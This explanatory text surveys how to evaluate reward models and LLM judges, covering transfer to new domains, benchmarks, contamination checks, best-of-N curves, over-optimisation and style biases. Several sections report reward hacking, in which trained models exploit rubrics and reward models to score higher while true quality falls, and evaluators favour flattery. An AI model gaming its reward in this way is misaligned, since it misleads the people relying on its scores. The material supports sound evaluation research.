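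A more controlled study has since confirmed that judges lose accuracy on unfamiliar responses, though by much less than the table might suggest. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired one correct and one incorrect answer to questions with an answer key, so the labels didn't depend on a model's judgment. Some judges were trained on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. Judges trained on strong models' answers did better on that same test, by up to 7.6 points. This difference is a transfer gap, because it can't be explained by strong models' mistakes being harder to spot. Judges trained on strong models' answers lost little when tested on weak models' answers, and sometimes gained. A judge's published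 score may therefore overstate how well it handles answers from models released since.

### New labels from people who know the field

Published tests rarely match a team's own material, and the alternative is to pay people to label some of it. The best worked example comes from machine translation, where metrics such as COMET are learned evaluators that score translations. COMET's developers fine-tuned it on human judgments from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose test texts come from a few recurring domains such as news. WMT's organisers had described fine-tuned metrics as robust to different domains, but their evidence came largely from those same domains.

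Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected about 25,000 new judgments of biomedical translations for *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*. The translations came from 21 participants in an earlier competition and covered 11 language directions. Linguists with medical experience marked each error and its severity. The researchers also commissioned new reference translations, because non-native speakers or translation software might have written the original ones.

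The researchers also had to account for the possibility that one test was harder than the other. Annotators found no error in 72% of the biomedical segments, against 45% of the WMT ones, and such differences affect how well any metric correlates with human judgment. As a baseline, they therefore used surface metrics such as BLEU, which count the words or characters that a translation shares with the reference and are not trained on any domain. The fine-tuned metrics correlated with human judgment much better than the surface metrics did on WMT text, but most of that lead disappeared on biomedical text, where some fine-tuned metrics did worse than the surface metrics. BERTScore, which uses a pretrained model but no human quality judgments, showed no such loss, which suggests that the fine-tuning was the cause. The comparison assumes that surface metrics work equally well in both fields, and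 the researchers say that their conclusions could change if that is wrong.

COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical text in absolute terms. An evaluator that transfers poorly can still be the best one available, so a team that finds a large drop should compare the evaluator with the alternatives before discarding it.

New labels can also go into training. Adding 1,000 biomedical labels raised COMET's correlation with human judgments from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. The correlation is Kendall's τ, the share of translation pairs that the metric orders as people do minus the share it orders the opposite way. Ignoring ties, the 6,000 labels raised the share of pairs COMET ordered as people do from about 64% to about 66%. The gain is modest in those terms, though Zouhar and colleagues call it dramatic, and more than half of it came from the first 1,000 labels.

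Several later studies reached similar conclusions. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) tested COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, on commercial material such as user-interface text and technical documentation. The labels came from corrections that editors had already made to machine translations, with the corrected version counted as the better one. COMETKiwi picked the corrected version only slightly more often than chance, although it did well on WMT pairs. A method that prompts GPT-4.1 for scores did even worse, so the weakness isn't limited to small fine-tuned metrics. Some corrections reflect only an editor's taste, which limits how accurate any evaluator could be. But training on a modest number of the edits raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points across the two text collections tested, so the edits did contain patterns that an evaluator could learn.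 *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) likewise reports that a COMET model fine-tuned on in-house judgments agreed with human judgments of in-house text better than the released version did.

The clearest failure is on internet memes. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), three leading metrics tended to rank translation methods in the opposite order to human judges, because they favoured literal renderings of the jokes. But *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) found that COMET performed fairly well on translations from the Greek of the ancient medical writer Galen. Distance from the training data therefore doesn't predict failure by itself. It seems to matter more whether good translations in the new field have qualities that the original raters marked down.

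A judge's agreement with new human labels also needs to be compared with how often people agree with each other, since people disagree too. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) checked a judge of meeting summaries against two annotators on 741 individual facts. The judge agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with each other on completeness, but less often on conciseness and faithfulness. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) formalizes this comparison by leaving out one annotator at a time and testing whether the judge matches the remaining annotators better than the omitted one does. If the judge does better than at least half of the annotators, the paper considers it a justified replacement for them.

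### A fixed benchmark and its arithmetic

A fixed benchmark is a published set of examples on which many developers report results, so a team can often look up an evaluator's score without running the benchmark itself. Most of the pairs in *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, were obtained semi-automatically and then checked by hand. It tests for one general notion of quality. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, RMGAP, each prompt calls for a particular style, to test whether an evaluator can change its standard when the user wants something different.

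Zhou and Li started from 5,551 prompts in seven public datasets and kept 3,371 after removing duplicates and unsuitable ones. They described style by formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each on a five-level scale. For each prompt, a language model from a pool of seven wrote four responses with clearly different style settings. A model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to suit that response better than the other three. Two paraphrases of each new prompt brought the total to 12 prompts per item. Two reviewer models filtered the results, with a third settling disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. The final benchmark has 1,097 items. The correct response to each prompt is therefore determined by how the prompt was written, and few of the labels come directly from human judgments.

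Of the 24 evaluators, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%. When choosing among all four responses, where chance is 25%, it picked the right one 49.16% of the time, just behind a much larger Qwen model at 49.27%.

To choose correctly among four, an evaluator must rank the right response above each of three others. If the three comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 69.97% would give

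$$0.6997^3 \approx 0.34$$

The actual figure is about 15 points higher, so the errors cluster. Some clustering is unavoidable because all three comparisons use the same score for the right response, and if that score is too low, several comparisons tend to be wrong at once. A random scorer gets half of its pairwise comparisons right, and cubing that gives 12.5%, but it picks the right one of four responses 25% of the time. One evaluator in the study, RM-Mistral-7B, has almost exactly these accuracies, with 50.01% on pairs and 25.15% on choices among four.

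To estimate how much of the difference this explains, suppose the four scores vary independently along bell curves of equal width, and the right response has a somewhat higher average. A pairwise accuracy of 69.97% then implies about 47% for the choice among four. The drop from 70% to 49% therefore mostly reflects the harder question. Only about 2 of the 15 points remain for other causes, such as prompts that an evaluator misreads altogether. On Zhou and Li's benchmark, pairwise accuracy and accuracy in choosing among four rank the leading evaluators almost identically, although Zhou and Li stress that good pairwise accuracy may not translate into good selection.

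They also measured how often an evaluator puts the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt. Skywork's model did so 57.95% of the time. The large Qwen model was almost as accurate but did so only 16.34% of the time. It had to write out a whole ranking, and the researchers shuffled the responses before each attempt, so the order of presentation may explain some of its inconsistency. High consistency isn't good in itself, since an evaluator that ignored the prompt would score 100%.

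RMGAP has narrow coverage. All the prompts are in English, and models wrote the responses and the tailored prompts. The mathematics and code answers are all correct, so a high score doesn't show that an evaluator can find an error. Zhou and Li also didn't check whether evaluators that do well on RMGAP produce better models in training.

### Pairs on which evaluators disagree

If two evaluators agree about a pair, the pair can't help anyone choose between them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore search a large unlabelled collection for the pairs on which two evaluators differ most. They rescale each evaluator's scores to run from 0 to 1. An evaluator's margin on a pair is its score for the first response minus its score for the second. For evaluators *A* and *B*, with margins *m<sub>A</sub>* and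 *m<sub>B</sub>*, they look for the prompt and pair of responses with the largest value of

$$|m_A - m_B|$$

If *A* gives the two responses 0.9 and 0.3, and *B* gives them 0.4 and 0.7, the margins are 0.6 and −0.3, and the discrepancy is 0.9. The formula can also select a pair on which both evaluators prefer the same response but by very different margins. If *A*'s margin is 0.8 and *B*'s is 0.1, the discrepancy is 0.7, but the pair can't show which evaluator is right.

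The researchers compared 10 evaluators on 1,000 prompts, each with five responses from different models. For each of the 45 possible pairings of evaluators, they selected the 10 response pairs with the largest discrepancies, for a total of 450. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, chose the better response in each pair. Its agreement with the evaluators ranged from 91.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to 24.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

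These percentages measure how the evaluators compare with each other, not how accurate they are. When two evaluators prefer opposite responses, exactly one of them matches the judge. If they disagree this way on every selected pair, the average over all evaluators must be 50%, however good or bad they are. The ten published rates average 49.9%.

An evaluator can be highly accurate overall and still score low on a test made only of pairs where it disagrees with another evaluator. Suppose that on 100 ordinary pairs, two evaluators are both right on 90, only the first is right on 6, only the second is right on 2, and neither is right on 2. The first is 96% accurate and the second is 92% accurate, so the second would still be usable. But on the 8 pairs where they disagree, the first is right 75% of the time and the second 25%.

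To check their results, Luo and colleagues compared Claude's choices on 200 of the selected pairs with the majority vote of three human researchers. Claude agreed with the majority 94.5% of the time, and two other language models did almost as well. So the evaluators disagreed about these pairs much more than people did. Using only 5 pairs per pairing of evaluators gave nearly the same ranking as using 100. Rankings were also similar across five repetitions with new prompts and models, but they were unstable when the same number of pairs was chosen at random.

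The rescaling is a possible weakness because it depends on each evaluator's highest and lowest scores. A single outlier can squeeze all the other scores close together, and the search would then find mainly pairs on which the opponent has an unusually large margin. If the opponent is most reliable when its margins are large, it would gain an advantage unrelated to its general accuracy.

### Why one evaluator can come first and seventh

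Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B leads RMGAP in pairwise accuracy but comes seventh of ten in the discrepancy competition. Four evaluators took part in both studies:

| Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy on RMGAP | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 67.99% | 24.9% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.33% | 49.9% |
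| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.66% | 44.1% |

The two newer Skywork models are ahead in the first column and behind in the second. On RMGAP, the prompt describes what the user needs, and the evaluator has to pick the one of four sound responses that fits. In the competition, the prompt usually lacks this description, and the judge applies a general standard that includes accuracy, clarity, conciseness and depth. An evaluator could be good at matching responses to requests and still judge general quality differently from Claude. In one published example, about whether a lemming would survive jumping off a cliff, a Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and the judge preferred the more comprehensive one.

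The competition's pairs depend on which evaluators take part, so adding an eleventh would change everyone's percentage, whereas RMGAP's pairs stay the same whichever evaluators are tested. Luo and colleagues treat their ranking, which differs considerably from RewardBench 2's, as a better guide to generalisation than fixed benchmarks. But four shared evaluators are too few to show which ranking is more trustworthy, and neither study tested how well the evaluators work in use. A team whose users state detailed preferences should give more weight to RMGAP, and one that wants a general sense of quality should give more to the competition.

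### Which test for which budget

A team with no money for labels can begin with published tests, preferably ones with human labels or an answer key. It should include an untrained baseline, such as always choosing the longer response, because an evaluator that barely beats that rule isn't very useful. The team may also already have human judgments. Hämmerl and colleagues used corrections by editors, and teams in other fields might use revised drafts or answers that support staff chose to send.

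A few hundred labeled pairs are enough for a useful test on the team's own material. With 400 randomly chosen pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that ordinary annotators cost 1.30 dollars a pair, so getting three labels for each pair would cost 1,560 dollars. Specialists cost more, and Zouhar and colleagues' linguists earned 27.50 to 37.50 dollars an hour.

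If the team only has to choose between two evaluators, it can save most of that money by running both on a random sample and asking people to label only the pairs on which the evaluators disagree. In the earlier example with 400 legal questions, people would need to label only 112 pairs, and the gap would still be exactly 12 points. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) applies the same idea to model updates. Its method needed a median of 70 labels to reach a decision, compared with 2,098 when labelling every example. This approach measures the gap between two evaluators, but measuring the accuracy of either would also require labels on some of the pairs where they agree.

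With ten or more candidates, a team can make a shortlist from relatively few judgments by running a discrepancy competition, which compares evaluators on pairs where they disagree. A language model can do most of the judging if people check a sample, although a judge from the same family as an evaluator's teacher may favour that evaluator. The team should then test the shortlisted evaluators on a random sample of its own pairs, since only a random sample shows how often such disagreements occur.

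A team with several thousand labels can measure accuracy separately for each type of task and use some of the labels for training. It has to choose the training labels before training begins. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned an evaluator on 4,500 of their selected pairs and raised its score on another benchmark by 3.1 points, but they could no longer use those pairs to test it.

### Checking for overlap with training data

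A good score means little if the evaluator saw the test during training. Researchers call this contamination, and it happens easily because developers build training sets and benchmarks from the same public prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several cases, including an overlap between UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

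When the training data is public, the standard check is to search it for word sequences that also appear in the test. RewardBench's maintainers found that Skywork's preference set overlapped with their benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) counts 5,402 contaminated training prompts in the first version and 445 in the cleaned one, using matches of more than seven words or word pieces. The evaluators scored higher after retraining on the cleaned data, perhaps because the removed pairs had poor labels. Overlap therefore doesn't always inflate a score, and retraining is the only way to find out whether it has.

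*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, notes that its word-matching search can't find test items that have been paraphrased or translated. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses a more thorough search. It looks for shared runs of 8 and 13 words and also compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A language model then checks which of the closest matches are real.

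The search for overlap with the training data should cover prompts as well as complete pairs. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new responses, some to questions from the judges' training data and some to unfamiliar questions. Nearly all the judges did better on the familiar questions. An evaluator can score higher on a benchmark because it has seen the prompts, even when every response is new.

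Many developers don't publish their training data, which leaves only indirect checks, such as comparing dates. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model. That rule is fairly safe for the base model's own training, but the evaluator's developers may have added newer data later, so the evaluator's release date matters too. A new benchmark may also build on older material. For example, RMGAP's prompts are newly written, but the tasks behind them come from public datasets.

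Another check is to rewrite the test. Luo and colleagues had a model turn their public prompts into new, more difficult versions before the competition. A team can have a model rewrite a sample of benchmark items in a similar way, but keep the difficulty as close as possible to the original, and run several evaluators on both versions. If one evaluator loses much more accuracy than the others, it was probably trained on the originals.

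## Checking that a good test score means a useful evaluator

Pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight, but best-of-N uses only the top-ranked response. Suppose an evaluator puts 16 responses in perfect order except that it ranks the worst one first. It gets only the 15 pairs that include that response wrong, out of 120, so its pairwise accuracy is 87.5%, yet best-of-16 returns the worst response. If an evaluator instead ranks the best response first and the other 15 in reverse order, its pairwise accuracy is only 12.5%, but best-of-16 returns the best response. Real evaluators are less extreme, but *Chasing the Tail* (2025) also concludes that performance depends more on how accurate the scores are among the best responses than on their average error.

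In reinforcement learning, the responses also change during training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between an evaluator's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it.

### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, and checked whether its scores predict how well evaluators perform in use. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In every domain except Ties, the evaluator must pick the one right response among four, so random guessing scores 25%.

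| Domain | Prompts | What the evaluator should prefer | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The response that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program that checks the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | A majority vote over sampled answers, then a manual check of each item |
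| Safety | 450 | The response that rightly refuses or rightly complies | A model applying a rubric, then a manual check of each item |
| Focus | 495 | The response that answers the question asked | Construction: the wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Any right answer over any wrong one | Manual writing and checking, with some help from AI |

Some of the factual errors were spontaneous, and others came from models told to make subtle mistakes. Evaluators were worse at spotting the spontaneous errors, so a test with only planted errors would probably overstate how well they spot errors.

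Ties contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. An evaluator gets full marks only if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread of its scores for the right ones. An evaluator that scored "red" far above "green" would push a model in training towards always saying red, a fault that pairwise accuracy can't detect.

Leading evaluators scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2 with 84.1%, but came last of ten in Luo and colleagues' discrepancy competition.

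### The same evaluators in selection and in training

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N by using Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model, to write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their best-of-16 results.

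That figure covers evaluators of widely varying quality, so it is less useful for choosing between two good ones. One evaluator with a benchmark score of 68.7 reached 52.4 in best-of-16, lower than the 53.6 reached by another with a benchmark score of 60.0. The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models got so many answers right that the choice among responses hardly mattered. A team with a stronger model can't assume the correlation will hold.

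For the training experiment, they used 17 of the reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and again started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The two columns below cover different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Evaluator's starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
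| Tulu | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The evaluator in the last row had the best benchmark score and the best best-of-16 result of the 17, but training with it barely changed the model's score. Training with the other two Llama-based evaluators did little better, giving scores of 55.8 and 56.4. By contrast, nine evaluators built from Tulu models and trained on prompts like those used in PPO all raised the model's score to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Accuracy did matter at the bottom of the range, where an evaluator that scored 6.1, whose training labels the researchers had deliberately reversed, lowered the model's score to 38.0.

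Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model, so sharing a pretrained model wasn't enough. The original RewardBench also gave the Llama-based evaluators its highest scores, so the problem isn't limited to the new benchmark. The evidence covers only three Llama-based evaluators and one model in training, and it doesn't establish a cause. If a team plans to use reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring evaluator, starting from a relative of the team's own model, instead of downloading the evaluator itself.

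### How an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* describes how a reward model can fail in training even if it ranks every pair correctly. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model being trained, then makes those that score above average more likely and the others less likely. The size of each update depends on how far the score is from the average. Suppose the model gives three responses equally often, and one evaluator scores them 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 while another scores them 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. Both evaluators rank the responses in the same order, so they have the same pairwise accuracy, but the second evaluator's scores produce updates that are 20 times smaller.

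The paper measures this separation by the reward variance. For two responses *y* and *y′* that the model gives independently to the same prompt, with scores *r*(*y*) and *r*(*y′*), it is

$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

The variance is about 0.107 for the first evaluator and 0.00027 for the second, which is 400 times less.

When the variance is small, the slope that training climbs is nearly flat. Earlier work had shown this, but the slope might still have steepened quickly once training was under way. The paper proves that it can't, because the rates at which the slope changes shrink along with the variance. The time needed to raise the true quality by a given amount is therefore at least proportional to

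$$\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

With 400 times less variance, this minimum is about 7.4 times higher. A model can therefore learn far more slowly from a perfectly accurate evaluator than from a very inaccurate one that happens to give one good response a very high score. The same evaluator can also suit one model and not another, because the variance depends on which responses the model tends to give. This could partly explain why Tulu learned so little from the Llama-based evaluators, but the benchmark results can't confirm it.

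Multiplying all the scores by 20 would solve the problem in this example, but not when an evaluator uses most of its range on responses that the model almost never gives. For the same reason, the paper put all evaluators on a common scale before comparing them in its experiments.

Those experiments trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a strong reward model in place of human judgment. One evaluator ranked responses exactly as that reward model did but scored them closer together, so it was 100% accurate and had a variance of 0.111. Another was right on only 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses and had a variance of 0.630. Training with the 100% accurate evaluator raised true quality significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with an imperfect evaluator worked better than training on the true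 scores, but with imperfect evaluators true quality levelled off sooner and could later fall.

After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of evaluators, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect, so they shouldn't be taken as typical. Variance without accuracy doesn't help either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the highest-variance model's own scores rose the most, but it was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match. Variance doesn't matter for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

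### Nine evaluators and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to measure quality, whereas both of the training experiments above used automatic tests or a stand-in model. They took nine reward models that did well on the original RewardBench and used each to choose preferred and rejected responses for 8,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each resulting dataset with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' responses.

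The best of the nine models scored 1216 on the site's scale and the untrained original scored 1178, which means the best model would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. A high place on a leading benchmark therefore didn't guarantee any improvement.

Frick and colleagues then looked for measures that would have predicted the votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 human preferences from the same site with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers and 32 responses each. Accuracy on the human preferences predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77, and an evaluator's accuracy in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes.

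Accuracy's strong result here doesn't contradict the argument about variance, because DPO used only which response the evaluator had ranked higher, not the distance between the scores. The correlation of 0.77 is also quite uncertain. With nine models, it is compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before finding the best. The negative correlation for RewardBench is no more certain, since all nine models had been chosen for doing well on it.

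Results from later benchmarks vary just as much. *RMB* (2024) found that having the evaluator pick the best of several responses generally predicted results better than having it compare pairs. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N and 0.37 with PPO, though both were higher than those of two rival benchmarks. Benchmarks also don't always agree with each other. *Omni-Reward* (2025) ranked ten models on its own Omni-RewardBench, which covers text, images, video, audio and 3D, and on a separate image benchmark, and found a correlation of 0.46 between the two rankings.

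### Over-optimisation

Optimising against an evaluator can also help up to a point and then do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. With more optimisation, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

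They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which says how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from the original. For best-of-N it is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or about 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the evaluator. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at *d* = 2, which means about 147 responses. Best-of-16 would already give 90% of the maximum gain. More training data for the evaluator raised the gold scores and reduced the decline.

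How much more data helps is the subject of a newer result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of labelled pairs and *K* the permitted KL divergence. Optimising harder than the data supports therefore gains nothing and may do harm. But extra data also pays off slowly. Going from 600 pairs to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the square root of log *M* by only 40%. For their smallest evaluator, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. As in 2022, a model supplied all the preferences.

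### Drawing a best-of-N curve

A team can find where its evaluator stops helping by plotting true quality against N. The team needs prompts from the target task, about 32 responses to each from the model it will use, and a way to judge quality that doesn't involve the evaluator. Frick and colleagues used tests with checkable answers and dropped prompts on which nearly all the responses were right or nearly all wrong, because no evaluator can make much difference on those prompts.

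For each N, the team averages the quality of the response that the evaluator would pick from N candidates. Averaging over all possible sets of N gives a steadier curve than drawing a few at random. Suppose a prompt has four responses and the evaluator's order, from top to bottom, is wrong, right, right, wrong:

| N | Right, evaluator's choice | Right, perfect choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
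| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

At N = 2, there are six pairs. The evaluator picks its top-ranked response in three of them, its second in two and its third in one, so its pick is right in three of the six. This is no better than chance, and at larger N the evaluator does worse than chance because larger sets are more likely to contain the response it overrates.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four shapes the curve can take when averaged over many prompts: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. If the curve rises and then falls, the team should set N at the peak and confirm the gain on fresh prompts. If the curve is flat, the evaluator isn't worth running for selection on this target, however accurate it is elsewhere.

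Where only people can judge quality, they can rate just the responses the evaluator picks rather than all 32. The team can put the responses to each prompt in random order and record the evaluator's pick from the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each doubling changes the pick half the time, so a prompt needs 3.5 ratings on average, and 100 prompts need about 350 instead of 3,200. The raters shouldn't know how many responses each pick was chosen from.

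### A short training run

A good best-of-N curve is enough for a team that will only select responses, but not for one that will do reinforcement learning, as the Llama-based evaluators showed. Before a full run, the team should sample several responses per prompt from its own model and check that the evaluator gives them different scores. It can then train for a few hundred steps, pausing about every 50 to have people compare the new responses with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 7 points, so the team shouldn't conclude much from one disappointing check.

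It helps to set the stopping rules before training starts. A reasonable rule is to stop when the evaluator's score has risen over two checks in a row but the human win rate has not, and to keep the checkpoint that people liked best. A limit on KL divergence can be a second rule, but the team can't take that limit from its best-of-N curve, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence for the same improvement. In their experiments, penalizing divergence worked no better than stopping early.

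*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a score based on lists of criteria, and tracked a separate gold score on a harder set of health questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined, while the training criteria's score on the same harder questions climbed to 72%. Anyone watching only the training criteria's score would have let the run continue to step 600 and ended with a worse model than the one at step 240.

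An overall human rating can hide a similar problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), also on medical questions, trained models covered more of the relevant points than the untrained model, but their answers were less appropriate by physicians' criteria. The score was a weighted sum, so meeting many easy criteria could make up for missing a critical one. Raters should therefore judge correctness and completeness separately.

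Problems often show up first in the responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that responses grew longer and contained more incorrect claims as they satisfied more criteria, though it doesn't establish that one caused the other. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Reading 20 of the highest-scoring responses at each check is an easy way to notice such patterns. If neither the evaluator's score nor the human win rate changes, the evaluator may not be distinguishing enough between the model's responses, and running the same training for longer probably isn't the best remedy.

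## Finding why an evaluator fails and choosing a remedy

An evaluator can lose accuracy on a new target for five reasons that recur in the literature: shortcuts, conflicting criteria, pretrained knowledge lost in fine-tuning, values carried over from the base model (the language model it starts from), and the form of the evaluator. A team can test for most of these with a few hundred examples or a few small training runs. Extra training data helps with only some of them, and each has at least one remedy that needs no synthetic data.

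### Shortcuts such as length and formatting

In many preference datasets, length or layout helps predict which response is preferred. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, when only one response used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. An evaluator that learns to favour lists will do well on this data and badly on a target task where the best answers are plain prose.

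A correlation between scores and length doesn't prove that an evaluator relies on length, because longer answers often contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore changed one feature at a time. They studied length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature. Because any rewrite also changes other things, GPT-4o then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair.

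Four reward models trained on Skywork data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at 0.36 with the reward models'.

The human judgments matter because an evaluator's strong preference isn't always a mistake. Evaluators chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. Reward models also chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of the individual pairs, not far from the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. A team that compared only the overall rates would have missed this disagreement. Three commercial models acting as judges, by contrast, chose flattery too often, in roughly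 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

Another test is to delete the prompt and have the evaluator score the responses alone. If it gets 74% of pairs right with the prompt and 70% without it, it is making little use of the prompt. Some accuracy without the prompt is legitimate, since a garbled response is bad whatever the prompt was. Running the test on both the source and target tasks helps. If accuracy without the prompt is 70% on the source and 45% on the target, the features that picked out the better response on the source favor the worse one more often than not on the target.

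On RMGAP, the benchmark by Zhou and Li, an evaluator that ignores the prompt gets exactly 50% of pairs right, because a response that suits one prompt is wrong for the others. A team can build a similar test from its own data by taking good answers to two related questions and checking that the evaluator's ranking reverses when the question changes. It can also add pairs in which one answer belongs to the other question to the training data, without having a model write anything. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a data augmentation method that also aims to separate signals that depend on the prompt from signals that don't.

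In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared three corrections that don't require retraining. A length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character. Local regression estimates the part of each score that length alone explains and subtracts it. Their own method finds neurons whose activity tracks five features of style, such as bold text and exclamation marks, and sets those neurons to their median values. The table shows results on the RM-Bench benchmark for FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3. The better response is the more polished one in the benchmark's easy pairs and the plainer one in its hard pairs.

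| Correction | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Local regression overcorrected, replacing a bias towards polish with a bias against it. The overall score does not show this at all. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that fixing neurons avoids such trade-offs, but with FsfairX it did so mainly by changing very little. On a second, smaller reward model, it raised accuracy on hard pairs by about 2 points and lowered it on easy ones by half a point.

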